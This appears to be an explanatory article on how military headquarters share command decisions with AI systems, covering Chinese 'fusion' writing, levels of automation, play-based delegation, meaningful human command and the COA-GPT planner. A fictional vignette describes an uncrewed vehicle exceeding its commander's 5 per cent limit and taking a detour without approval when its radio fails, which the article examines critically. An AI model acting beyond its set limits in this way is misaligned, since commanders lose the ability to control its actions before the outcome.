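# Human-machine fusion in military command: how officers and AI systems share decisions

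## What does it mean to share a military command decision with a machine?

Human-machine fusion in military command means designing headquarters systems so that human judgement and machine computation work together on a decision from the first report to the last correction. The term translates the Chinese 人机融合 and is most common among engineers and officers who write about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Western forces usually use the term human-machine teaming for people and AI systems working on a shared task. In both cases, an officer normally keeps formal authority, while software sorts incoming reports, predicts what may happen, proposes plans and sometimes carries out parts of them.

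### How a headquarters decides

Command is the authority to set a force's aims and the responsibility for them. Control is directing the work towards those aims and correcting it when things go wrong. A commander holds command personally but exercises much of the control through a staff of officers who specialise in intelligence, operations, supply or communications and prepare the decisions the commander makes.

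A battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, must send fuel, water and spare parts overnight to a company forty kilometres away. The staff first gathers information on the roads, the weather, the load limits of bridges and the number of working trucks. Then it judges the situation, which takes more than adding up the reports, because a bridge that stood on Monday may be down by Wednesday, and rain that does a tarred road no harm can close a forest track. The staff then works out several courses of action, or candidate plans, for the commander. The main road over the bridge takes two hours. A valley road that avoids the bridge takes three and a half. The forest track takes three hours under tree cover but may not bear the heaviest trucks. The staff compares the three for time, risk and the consequences of failure, and the commander chooses the valley road. Supervision then lasts until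 the trucks are back. If a landslide blocks the valley, the staff has to judge and compare again, which is why soldiers describe the process as a cycle.

The order comes with a short statement of the commander's intent, which is the purpose and desired end state of the operation. Here the intent might be that the company can move at dawn with full tanks. If the radio fails and the road closes, the officer leading the column knows from that statement, as he would not from the route alone, that fuel matters more than water or spare parts, and he can send the tankers ahead by the track.

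The commander also has decision authority over the route, meaning the recognised right to choose it. The supply officer has no such right, but by reporting that the track is unfit, she may have more influence on the choice than the commander does.

### Influence without authority

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Soldiers and engineers describe that person as in, on or out of the loop. An officer in the loop must approve each action, so no truck leaves until the commander accepts the route. An officer on the loop watches the software dispatch and reroute trucks, and can stop it. When the officer is out of the loop, the software does this without any human involvement. In *Command Confrontation*, a study of PLA command written for a Dutch research institute, Kania (2025) finds several armed forces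 debating which of the three positions future commanders should occupy.

Labels such as "human on the loop" are less precise than they seem. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review of the field, describes a human on the loop as having decision rights equal to the machine's and stepping in when a task is beyond the machine. The more common view is that an officer who can halt a system at any moment has authority over it. Engineers have devised more detailed schemes for dividing authority, but even an exact scheme leaves out much of what happens in a headquarters.

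Suppose a planning program finds twelve possible routes for a supply column. It drops every route whose load rating is more than thirty days old, ranks the rest by travel time and displays the top three. Nobody has surveyed the forest track since spring, so it never appears. The commander studies the three routes and approves one. He was fully in the loop and kept all his authority, but a rule about survey dates that a programmer wrote months earlier had already excluded the track. A human supply officer also filters routes, but the commander can ask her what she left out, and she may mention the track without being asked. A program shows the routes it dropped, on request or automatically, only if its designers provided for that.

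Peter Layton makes a broader version of this point in *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. He argues that support software favours what people can count, such as travel time and fuel consumption, over things like a driver's sense that the next village has turned hostile. His main case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify people it believed to be associated with Hamas. Humans approved every target, often after only about 20 seconds, and reportedly treated the output as they would a colleague's. Foot soldiers, who were quick to find, came to dominate the lists ahead of more important commanders. Layton sees this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking. He relies on published accounts and hedges his claims accordingly.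 If those accounts are right, target selection followed what the software did well, even though humans approved every target.

Layton also suggests that AI-supported staffs will drift towards static, attritional fighting, because AI can count losses but not measure an enemy's will. He cites the war in Ukraine in 2023 as a possible example, though he calls the link "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields, artillery and drones adequately explain the stalemate there. His premise also fits route-scoring programs better than language models, which work from written reports as well as figures. Kania expects that language models could help PLA planners generate courses of action.

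### Where the idea of fusion comes from

The hope of a close partnership between people and computers is older than most of the technology. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) borrowed the biologists' word for two unlike organisms living in close union. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. Together they would make decisions and control complex situations without depending rigidly on programs written in advance. Licklider said that no such partnership existed yet, but he hoped that before many years brains and machines would be "coupled together very tightly". For the battalion, his scheme would leave the commander's intent and the final choice in human hands.

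In China, Long Shengzhao began a separate line of work in 1981 when he founded man-machine-environment system engineering under the guidance of the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen. Shanghai Maritime University, which has co-organised a conference in the field, describes it as the study of how best to combine the three elements, with safety and efficiency among its goals. This aim is broader than Licklider's but requires a less close partnership between human and machine, since a well-designed cockpit would meet it.

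The idea of deciding together entered Chinese engineering more explicitly in 1995, when Chen and Lu's *人机一体化系统科学与技术* ("The science and technology of human-machine integrated systems") proposed systems in which human and machine would hold equal positions, do what each does best, and perceive, think, decide and work jointly. Chen and Lu also called the design human-centred, but did not explain how that fits with equality when the two sides disagree. A 2003 paper by Qian Dalin and Liu used the word "fusion" for decision support in its English title, *Multi-Subject Guidance to Study on Human-Computer Fusion Decision Intelligence Support*, so this use of the word is older than the present generation of AI.

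Military interest rose after 2016, when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat leading human players and set off a debate in the PLA about the future of command. Liu Guozhi, who then directed the Science and Technology Commission of the PLA's governing body, the Central Military Commission, predicted that human-machine hybrid intelligence would become the "highest form of future intelligence". His forecast did not describe a working system. Kania dates the remark to 2016, but the Chinese broadcasts she cites are from March and October 2017. Liu used the term 混合 ("mixed" or "hybrid"), but later writers switch between it and 融合 ("fused").

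The most complete recent definition is in the 2025 review by Li and colleagues, which describes human-machine fusion intelligence as a new form of intelligence that combines "physiological and physical characteristics" and draws on the complementary strengths of people and machines. People bring intuitive judgement and an understanding of context, while machines bring fast calculation and the analysis of large bodies of data. The proposed architecture has a layer for situational awareness, which collects and combines data and analyses the situation, and above it a layer for decisions, which may be human-led, machine-led or collaborative. This resembles the cycle of the supply column. Li and colleagues concede that the field is in its infancy and lacks a unified theory, and that problems of trust and ethics prevent such systems from operating independently where safety is critical.

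### Fusion and teaming compared

That definition is wide enough to cover a great deal of ordinary equipment. Li and colleagues list eight military examples of fusion, all of them American programmes or products. They include Palantir Gotham, a platform for combining and displaying data; the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which coordinates fire missions; and Aegis, the combat system that detects, tracks and engages aircraft and missiles from warships. Western officers would call most of these command-and-control or decision-support systems. Xu, Gao and Ge (2024), Chinese specialists in human factors, use the Western term when they describe a historic shift from human-computer interaction to human-AI teaming. Layton's RUSI commentary on teaming describes a shared cognition in which the agency of the team is the sum of human and artificial intelligence, and no Chinese definition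 of fusion goes much further. For equipment now in service, then, "fusion" and "teaming" are largely different words for the same thing.

In plans for the future, fusion differs from teamwork in more than name. Iida (2022), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveys PLA writing in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* and cites a 2020 article by Xu Chunlei and two co-writers in the PLA's newspaper. They contrast present command systems, which they call external tools of the human brain, with a future "command brain" that would be an extension of it. In a team, one can ask which member proposed a route. If fusion in this strong sense ever succeeded, that question might have no answer. Yet Li and colleagues count a traceable decision path and clear lines of accountability among the benefits of fusion. These aims are in tension, because a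 traceable path requires a record of what the officer and the machine each contributed. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an age of human-machine symbiosis"), are more cautious and list the allocation of decision power among the unsolved problems of joint decisions.

Chinese and Western debates also differ in emphasis, although there is no single Chinese position. Kania judges that the PLA debate has been relatively pragmatic, focusing on operational advantage, while Western discussion has more often treated traditional forms of human control as requirements in themselves. This comparison covers the debate, not the official rules on human judgement. She adds that PLA leaders have tended to recognise the importance of the human element. Some PLA writers go further. Iida quotes Wang Ronghui, of an army armoured-forces academy, as saying that people will remain the decisive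 factor in war however far AI develops.

### Why armed forces want it

The most common argument for sharing command decisions with machines is the volume of data. Satellites, drones and radios deliver more reports than a staff can read, and the reports quickly go out of date. Dong Jianmin, another of the PLA writers in Iida's survey, argued in 2019 that human brains and senses cannot take in so much fast-changing information, so decisions that rest on commanders alone will come too late to be useful. Writers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science apply the same reasoning to air, missile and network defence, where they fear that humans react too slowly. These arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurements, and they are stronger for some tasks than others. They are more convincing for missile defence, where seconds matter, than for a supply column that leaves in six hours, when the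 staff have time to telephone someone about the bridge.

Armies also want smaller headquarters. A large command post, with its tents, generators and radio traffic, is easy to find and strike. If software took over part of the collating and drafting, fewer officers could run the battle from several scattered places. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defence University, whom Iida also discusses, similarly imagines a "cloud brain" that connects dispersed units and reconfigures itself after a cyberattack. But a small staff would depend on its software, because it would have few people to do the work by hand if the software were lost.

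In China, doubts about commanders' abilities are a further motive. In 2015 PLA leaders, including Xi Jinping, began to complain of the "five incapables" (五个不会). As Kania lists them, some commanders could not judge a situation, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The list covers nearly the whole decision cycle, and a system that assessed the situation and proposed courses of action would seem to help with the very tasks these officers fail at.

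It is harder to say how far the complaint drove the PLA towards AI. Kania described the direct response as training, through more realistic exercises against specialised opposing forces, efforts to improve junior commanders, and a reformed curriculum at the National Defence University. PLA commentaries still suggest that the problem is not fully resolved, though she warns against dismissing a decade of progress. Meanwhile, a 2017 national plan listed command decision-making as one use for AI, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology built systems called War Skull, which began in wargames and have reportedly moved towards operational use. PLA wargaming experts recognise that a real battlefield is far more complex and uncertain than a game. Software is also an awkward remedy for weak commanders, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will struggle to tell when the machine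 is wrong.

Wang, Wen and Xiang (2024), in *Research status of collaboration and optimization method for human-machine fusion system*, call human-machine fusion a key factor in determining the form of future war. Much of the practical difficulty lies in the interface through which officer and machine exchange information. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Progress in application of multimodal human-machine interaction technology in combat planning system*, write that current planning systems fall short mainly in combining the instructions a user gives through several channels, such as speech and gesture, and in making decisions jointly.

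Designers have taken three approaches to the interface. An intention-oriented interface takes or infers the user's goal, such as getting fuel to the company before dawn, and works out the steps. Anthropomorphic interaction gives the machine human traits such as speech, a name or a staff role, so that a commander can question it much as he would the supply officer. Wearable human-machine computing puts displays, sensors and processors on the officer's body to give him information, monitor him for conditions such as fatigue, or both.

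## How can authority over a decision be divided?

Whichever kind of interface a headquarters adopts, someone has to decide in advance what the software may do without human approval. Engineers began classifying the options in the 1970s for underwater robots, and later military schemes draw heavily on their work.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could operate a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms under water. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The wording has changed a little over the years. In the form most engineers now use, the levels are:

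1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
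9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

For the battalion's fuel, the software would show the commander all twelve routes at level 2, the best three at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it sends the order to the drivers once he accepts the recommendation. At level 6 the trucks leave in ten minutes unless he objects, and at level 7 they leave and the software then tells him. He is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up he has no part in the choice, although he may still be able to call the trucks back.

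Sheridan's scale gives a single number, which is useful in a specification, but its lower levels describe who chooses, while its upper levels mostly describe what the person is told afterwards. More automation may not always mean less human control, though the scale implies that it does. For example, software that checks every bridge report may leave a commander better able to choose a route. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he had expected.

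Engineers working on underwater robotic arms at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s also drew a simpler distinction. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when one hands the task to the other. Much of the trouble with divided authority starts during these handovers.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split the decision into four stages and gave each its own level. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. For the supply column they look like this:

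| Stage | Work for the supply column | With little automation | With heavy automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finding out about roads, bridges, weather and trucks | Staff telephone units and read reports | Software collects the reports and discards those it rates as stale |
| Analysing information | Estimating travel times and whether the track will bear a tanker | Staff work from maps and load tables | Software predicts time, load and risk for every route |
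| Selecting a decision | Choosing the main road, the valley road or the forest track | The commander compares the routes and picks one | Software picks a route, with or without a chance to veto it |
| Implementing the action | Sending orders, dispatching trucks and rerouting them | Officers brief the drivers and radio any changes | Software sends the orders and reroutes the trucks |

Two headquarters might both describe their systems as level 5 because the commander approves the route. But in one, staff officers gather the reports and draw up the candidate routes, while in the other, software does both. Rating each of the four stages separately shows this difference, which is lost on the single scale.

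Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to choose each level of automation first by its likely effects on the person, including workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how harmful a bad outcome would be. By those criteria, a battalion might heavily automate the collection of reports but barely automate the choice of route.

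*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a split of this kind in a flying task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots made the most tracking errors when they did everything by hand, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone is enough reason for pilots to keep control of weapon release. However, the advantage over full automation was in monitoring speed, which does not show that pilots made better decisions about when to fire.

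More recent military schemes also divide decisions by stage. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines roles for commanders, staffs and AI systems at each step of the Military Decision-Making Process, the US Army's standard planning procedure. In China, *Study on Human-Machine Hybrid Intelligent Decision-making Paradigm and Its Operational Application* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2024) classifies hybrid decision-making by stage and by the means people and machines use to interact. It too distinguishes a human in, on and outside the loop. Ding, Feng and colleagues complain that few studies describe how a complete decision system for combat would fit together.

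### Approval and veto

If the officer does nothing, the trucks stay where they are at level 5, which requires approval, but leave at level 6, which gives the officer a veto. If the officer's radio fails overnight, requiring approval may leave the company without fuel at dawn, while relying on a veto may send the column down a road nobody has examined. A designer has to judge which outcome is worse, and the answer may differ between fuel and artillery.

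The two rules also use the officer's time differently. Suppose the software proposes thirty route changes in a night and each takes two minutes to judge. If the officer must approve every change, he spends an hour on them over thirty interruptions, and the trucks wait for each answer. With a veto, he can spend that hour on the five changes that look odd, though he may not be able to stop a bad one in the time allowed. Many headquarters would probably want a mixture, with approval for the departure and a veto over small detours.

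An officer can also approve a whole sequence of actions in advance. The underwater arm at MIT worked this way. The operator stored a string of commands, for example to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, and ran them by pressing one button. While they ran, he could halt the arm with a stop button or take over by pulling the control stick.

### Delegation by plays

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) based their approach on how people delegate work to one another. A supply officer, for example, tells her sergeant which job she wants done, how much of it she has already decided and what he may decide himself. They therefore redefined a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations attached to particular tasks, rather than a number on a scale.

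Miller and Parasuraman's method requires the person and the machine to share a hierarchical model of the task. "Resupply the company by night" might sit at the top, with loading, choosing a route, moving, unloading and returning beneath it. The officer can delegate the whole task, or specify one part, such as taking the valley road, and leave the rest to the machine. Miller and Parasuraman compare this to a sports team's playbook, where a short call is enough because everyone has learned the play. They also describe a prototype for planning drone missions. Calling a play takes seconds. Adding instructions takes longer, and reviewing the resulting plan takes longer still, but the officer then has a better idea of what the machine will do.

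The US Air Force Research Laboratory led work on IMPACT, a control station built on the same idea. The operator names a type of play and a place, and the software works out the other details, including a route that avoids no-fly zones. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, the software also monitors the play and alerts the operator if a vehicle will arrive late. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that operators could manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

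That is good evidence that one person can direct several machines through short calls, at least in simulation. Plays work less well in situations the playbook doesn't cover. If a landslide closes the valley road and refugees fill the main one, the call "resupply by night" may lead the system to search sensibly for another route or to produce a plan that assumes empty roads, and the officer has to notice which.

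### Three modes in the Chinese review

*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, assigns the lead according to the kind of task. Human-led decisions suit open-ended tasks with high uncertainty. The officer stays in the loop, and software extends what he can see and work out. Machine-led decisions suit tasks with less uncertainty, for which designers build models of human thinking into an automated process. Collaborative decisions suit tasks where officer and machine have complementary strengths, and the two cooperate as equals. In the battalion, software might take the lead in deciding how much fuel to load, the commander might take the lead in judging whether the next village has turned hostile, and the two might choose the route together.

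Sorting tasks by uncertainty is sensible, but it leaves out the stakes. An officer can be nearly certain of a decision that would be disastrous if wrong, such as sending vehicles across a bridge whose long-trusted load rating contains a misprint. Someone also has to measure the uncertainty, and a program may report high confidence in conditions it has never met because its data contains nothing to indicate otherwise.

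The collaborative mode has the same difficulty as Chen and Lu's equal partnership of 1995. If the commander prefers the valley road and the software recommends the forest track, the headquarters needs a rule for settling the disagreement, and almost any rule gives one of them more authority than the other. Li and colleagues also list mechanisms for dynamic task allocation as a direction for future research, so their three modes do not yet include a reliable way to move between them.

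### Meaningful Human Command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that officers divide authority with machines as they already do with one another under mission command. Under this doctrine, which most Western armed forces profess and trace to the Prussian army, a commander says what he wants and why, sets limits and leaves his subordinates to work out how to do it. With a machine, the officer would keep command, which covers the purpose, the acceptable risk and responsibility for the result. He would delegate control, meaning the execution, to the machine, which would act within his intent.

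They propose the idea as a replacement for meaningful human control, a contested standard under which people need enough information, time and power to determine the use of force. They object to that standard largely on practical grounds, because continuous supervision needs a continuous radio link, which an enemy will try to jam, and loses much of the speed that armies want from the machine. They take the phrase from Devitt, who used it in 2023 for something more like a patient's advance care directive, in which a commander specifies beforehand what a system may do in a range of situations.

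Hepworth and colleagues explain the proposal through a fictional vignette. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Anti-aircraft threats rule out evacuation by air, so the commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to evacuate the soldier. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the second runs partly under trees but may be blocked, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow.

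The commander picks the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify him with a recommendation. It then repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to him.

Human subordinates also give such briefings. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two kinds. In one, subordinates restate the mission, and in the other they explain their routes, risks and timings. The researchers connect a failure to brief in this way with the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where units relied on radio without briefing face to face and an American A-10 attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

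On the way to the hospital, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 or 3 per cent to the journey time, which is within its limit, and it sends the commander a short note. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message fails because it is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

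Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, mission command's term for independent action that serves the commander's intent. A good human driver might well have done the same. But the order was vague on important points. It required the vehicle to notify the commander without saying whether it had to wait for an answer or what it should do if it could not reach him. It also did not say whether the 5 per cent applied to each deviation or to the whole journey. If the 7 per cent did not include the earlier slowing, the total came to 9 or 10. This design gives the vehicle more freedom when the link drops. Another designer could have made it stop instead, in which case the soldier might have died.

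The paper also relies too heavily on the story. In 2020 Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to machines, and answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for shared understanding and initiative. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply, because the machine cannot trust anyone. The story can make their meaning clear, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle would behave as well as the invented one. They acknowledge that a working system would need the commander's intent in a form a machine can process, and that researchers have yet to define what it means for a machine to understand a mission, let alone measure it.

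The order of seniority they propose may at least suit soldiers. In a 2024 study they cite by Lushenko and Sparrow, US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where a machine gave the directions.

### Authority that changes

The vehicle gained more authority when its radio failed. Designers can shift authority for other reasons too. Miller and Parasuraman distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes how authority is divided, from adaptable automation, in which the person does. They favour adaptable automation because supervisors then know what they have delegated.

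The usual argument for letting the system decide when to take over tasks is that an overloaded officer may be too busy to delegate. Some designs would use sensors on the officer's body to trigger the handover. In field exercises run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA at US Army urban training sites, a single commander directed a mixed swarm of robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports on the final exercise, in which researchers estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. A system that responded to every crossing would have taken over tasks often, perhaps unnecessarily.

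How much authority a machine receives can also depend on its record. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that armed forces should treat AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps, as subordinates who qualify job by job. He warns against judging an agent by a single measure. In test results published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, he found that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. A commander who knew only the first result would trust the model with the wrong tasks. Nichols also holds that an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions, so the commander must own every authority and risk. His own experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby project that buys underpriced computer hardware.

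The US Army Cyber Command formally qualifies AI agents task by task. Ceder reports in *Military Times* that a governance board there decides whether an agent may continue doing a task without human intervention. Each agent has the same work role as a human and is trained for it in the same way. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that for now all the work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" and that agents checked in with the human team every day.

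Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If that is right, a daily check would cover about three months of an officer's work. Such a check may be good, but it is not the approval of each action that "in the loop" normally means. The figure comes from the command itself. Ceder does not report what error rate the board would accept before it let an agent work alone.

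### The price of waiting

Arguments for delegation tend to rest on a tradeoff between mistakes and delay. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman work out a version of this tradeoff for detecting failures. Their rule compares the expected value of relying on a human with that of relying on automation. It requires the probability that each will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, how likely a failure is, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

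A simpler rule is enough to show how the trade works. Let *e* be the probability of a wrong decision, *C* the cost of one, *t* the minutes the decision takes and *d* the cost of each minute's delay. With *m* for the machine and *h* for the human, the officer should delegate when

e_m·C + d·t_m < e_h·C + d·t_h

In a hypothetical case, a landslide has stopped the supply column at a fork. The software chooses a new road in six seconds and is wrong 8 per cent of the time, while the officer needs five minutes and is wrong 4 per cent of the time. A wrong turn carries a penalty of 100 points, mostly for lost hours and fuel.

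| Situation | Cost of an error (C) | Cost of delay per minute (d) | Expected cost, machine | Expected cost, officer | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 100 | 0.5 | 8.05 | 6.5 | Officer |
| Enemy drones nearby | 100 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | Machine |
| Drones nearby, weak bridge on one road | 1,000 | 1 | 80.1 | 45 | Officer |

Skill levels are the same in every row. With an error cost of 100 points, delegation is justified once each minute of delay loses more than about 0.82 points. With an error cost of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 8.2, so the drones would have to be roughly ten times as dangerous.

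The result in the second row is sensitive to small changes in the software's error rate. If the true rate were 9 per cent, the software's expected cost would be 9.1 and the officer should decide instead. The software's advantage disappears at about 8.9 per cent, and a board would need more than three thousand comparable trials to distinguish that rate from 8 per cent with ordinary statistical confidence. An army might collect that many trials for sorting network alerts, but is unlikely to have them for night detours around landslides.

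The rule also assumes that one side decides alone. Suppose instead that the officer spends one minute checking the machine's choice, and this cuts the error rate to 6 per cent. With drones nearby, the expected loss is then 7, which is lower than if either the officer or the machine decided alone. Experiments would have to show whether people catch machine errors that well.

This rule handles harm to people poorly. Including a death in *C* requires an exchange rate between lives and minutes, and people don't generally agree on one. The people harmed by an error are often not those who gain the time, so a trade that benefits the battalion may be very bad for a family living beside the road. The rule also counts a wrongful death the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Madison and colleagues summarise, rejects that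 assumption and holds that killing should involve human intent. In its view, some decisions should stay with people whatever the value of *d*.

The trade-off remains, however, even if people refuse to put a value on it. In the casualty vignette, delay could kill the soldier just as a wrong turn could, so a commander who insists on deciding everything himself has accepted a risk on the soldier's behalf. A workable compromise is to exclude decisions that may directly kill someone from the calculation and use it for the rest. That distinction is blurred for a supply column, because a badly chosen road can lead it into an ambush.

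### Where the schemes break down

The planning program that kept the forest track off the commander's screen would score 3 on the ten-level scale, well towards the human end. Rating it on the four stages is more informative, because this would show heavy automation in gathering and analysing information. The rating would show that the software filtered the reports but not how, so a commander would still have to ask. Madison and colleagues warn that human control could shrink to supervising AI outputs without adequately understanding them.

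Delegation within bounds has a similar weakness. In the vignette, the vehicle drew up all three routes. The 5 per cent limit was a share of the expected travel time, which the vehicle probably also estimated. If so, an overestimate would have given it more leeway. A fixed arrival time would have been a harder limit to stretch.

Schemes that move authority between a person and a machine depend on the person being ready to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase problems with its human operators when designers leave them responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator gets little practice while the machine runs well, then has to take over when something goes wrong and the work is hardest. The flying experiment fits her argument, since monitoring was slower under full automation. The Chinese review's rule that people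 should lead when uncertainty is high could cause the same problem, unless officers also make some of the easy decisions to stay in practice.

When the operator of MIT's underwater arm took over from the computer, his control lever and the arm were often in different positions, so the engineers had to add a special state to realign them. A commander who takes back a supply operation from an AI system has a similar mismatch between where he thinks the trucks are and where they actually are, but he has no such mechanism to correct it.

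Finally, bounds are useful only if the system keeps to them, and even a system that does may do something nobody intended. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a logistics vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its program weights familiar data. Soldiers might take this for affection.

The casualty vehicle broke its limit for a good reason, but the commander could say so only afterwards, when he knew the outcome. When the message failed, he could not tell whether the vehicle was following his intent or had misinterpreted it. An army could enforce the limit with separate software that stops the vehicle at 5 per cent whatever the main system proposes. In this case, that software would have kept the vehicle within its limit but left the soldier at the fallen tree.

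## How does a machine work out what the commander wants?

A machine can act within a commander's intent only if it has that intent in a form it can use. Engineers use the word "intention" for two things. One is the purpose of an operation, such as having the company ready to move at dawn. The commander has usually stated this purpose, and the hard part is turning the statement into goals and limits that a planning program can calculate with. The other is what a user wants from the screen at this moment, such as a closer view of the bridge. The user may not have stated this, so the software has to infer it from her gaze, her hand movements or electrical signals from her scalp.

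Designers of intention-oriented interfaces work on both problems, but progress on one does little to solve the other. An eye tracker may show that the supply officer is studying the bridge, but not whether she is thinking of crossing it, repairing it or keeping the trucks away from it.

### From a sentence to a plan

Suppose the battalion commander types this order: "Get fuel, water and spares to the company tonight so that it can move at dawn with full tanks. Fuel comes first. Stay off the bridge, and keep under trees where you can." A planning program needs a test of success, a list of things it must not do and some way to rank the plans that remain. One possible translation is:

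| The commander's words | What the program works with |
|---|---|
| "so that it can move at dawn with full tanks" | Goal: every vehicle in the company refuelled by 05:00 |
| "Fuel comes first" | Priority: if some trucks cannot go, send the tankers |
| "Stay off the bridge" | Constraint: exclude every route that crosses it |
| "keep under trees where you can" | Preference: a penalty for each kilometre in the open |

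A constraint removes plans from consideration, while a preference only makes them less attractive. Among the plans that break no constraint, the program picks the plan *p* with the highest score:

V(p) = w₁·f₁(p) + w₂·f₂(p) + …

Each *f* measures how well the plan does on one goal or preference, and each *w* is its weight. The commander's order doesn't specify the weights. "Where you can" might justify a delay of ten minutes or an hour, and if the commander doesn't choose the weights, the system will use defaults set by an engineer.

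*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how officers might give such instructions in a future US Army headquarters. Its examples include the objective "Take control of the enemy asset" and a constraint to stay 800 to 1,000 metres above mountain terrain. Officers could also change the weights, or correct a plan by telling the software to approach from the other side. In one invented case, the enemy has "weaponized trees", so the planner must avoid them. The supply column's preference for tree cover would then have to be reversed.

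Once the goals and limits are set, the software generates candidate plans. With the bridge excluded, the valley road and the forest track remain. A simulation runs the column down each route many times, with breakdowns, slow drivers and blocked stretches, and counts how often the company is ready by dawn. The staff study the results and correct the plan, or the goals if they find they asked for the wrong thing.

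### COA-GPT

Language models have made the first step much easier, because an officer can write the order in ordinary prose. At the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built *COA-GPT*, an early system that goes from text to simulation. It ran on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which could read images. Today's models are far more capable, so its scores are out of date, but it is still a clear example of how the steps fit together.

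Goecks and Waytowich wrote a long prompt instead of retraining the model. The prompt contained short extracts from military doctrine, a template for a plan, and two commands the model could give to a unit. One command told the unit to move to a point on the map and fight anything on the way. The other told it to go after a particular enemy unit. The prompt also included the mission in a single sentence, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides.

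Within seconds the model returned a named plan, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. The system drew the commands as arrows on a map. A user could type corrections and see a new version, and the approved plan then ran in simulation. Software can execute such a plan only if the plan follows the format exactly, and both people and models make mistakes with it. For example, the sample plan in the prompt includes a command, "move_unit", that is not on the list of permitted commands.

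The test took place in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game that the laboratory had modified to represent an attack called Operation TigerClaw. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armour, had to cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The game's standard program controlled seventeen enemy units. The enemy ground forces held fixed positions at the crossings, and the aviation unit flew a set patrol.

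Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, the best of them over 112,000 simulated battles. They also had a human expert play it fifteen times with a mouse and keyboard. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times. COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the trained programs when it worked from text alone, without corrections. The version that also received a map image did about as well as the trained programs. Two rounds of corrections raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below the expert's average.

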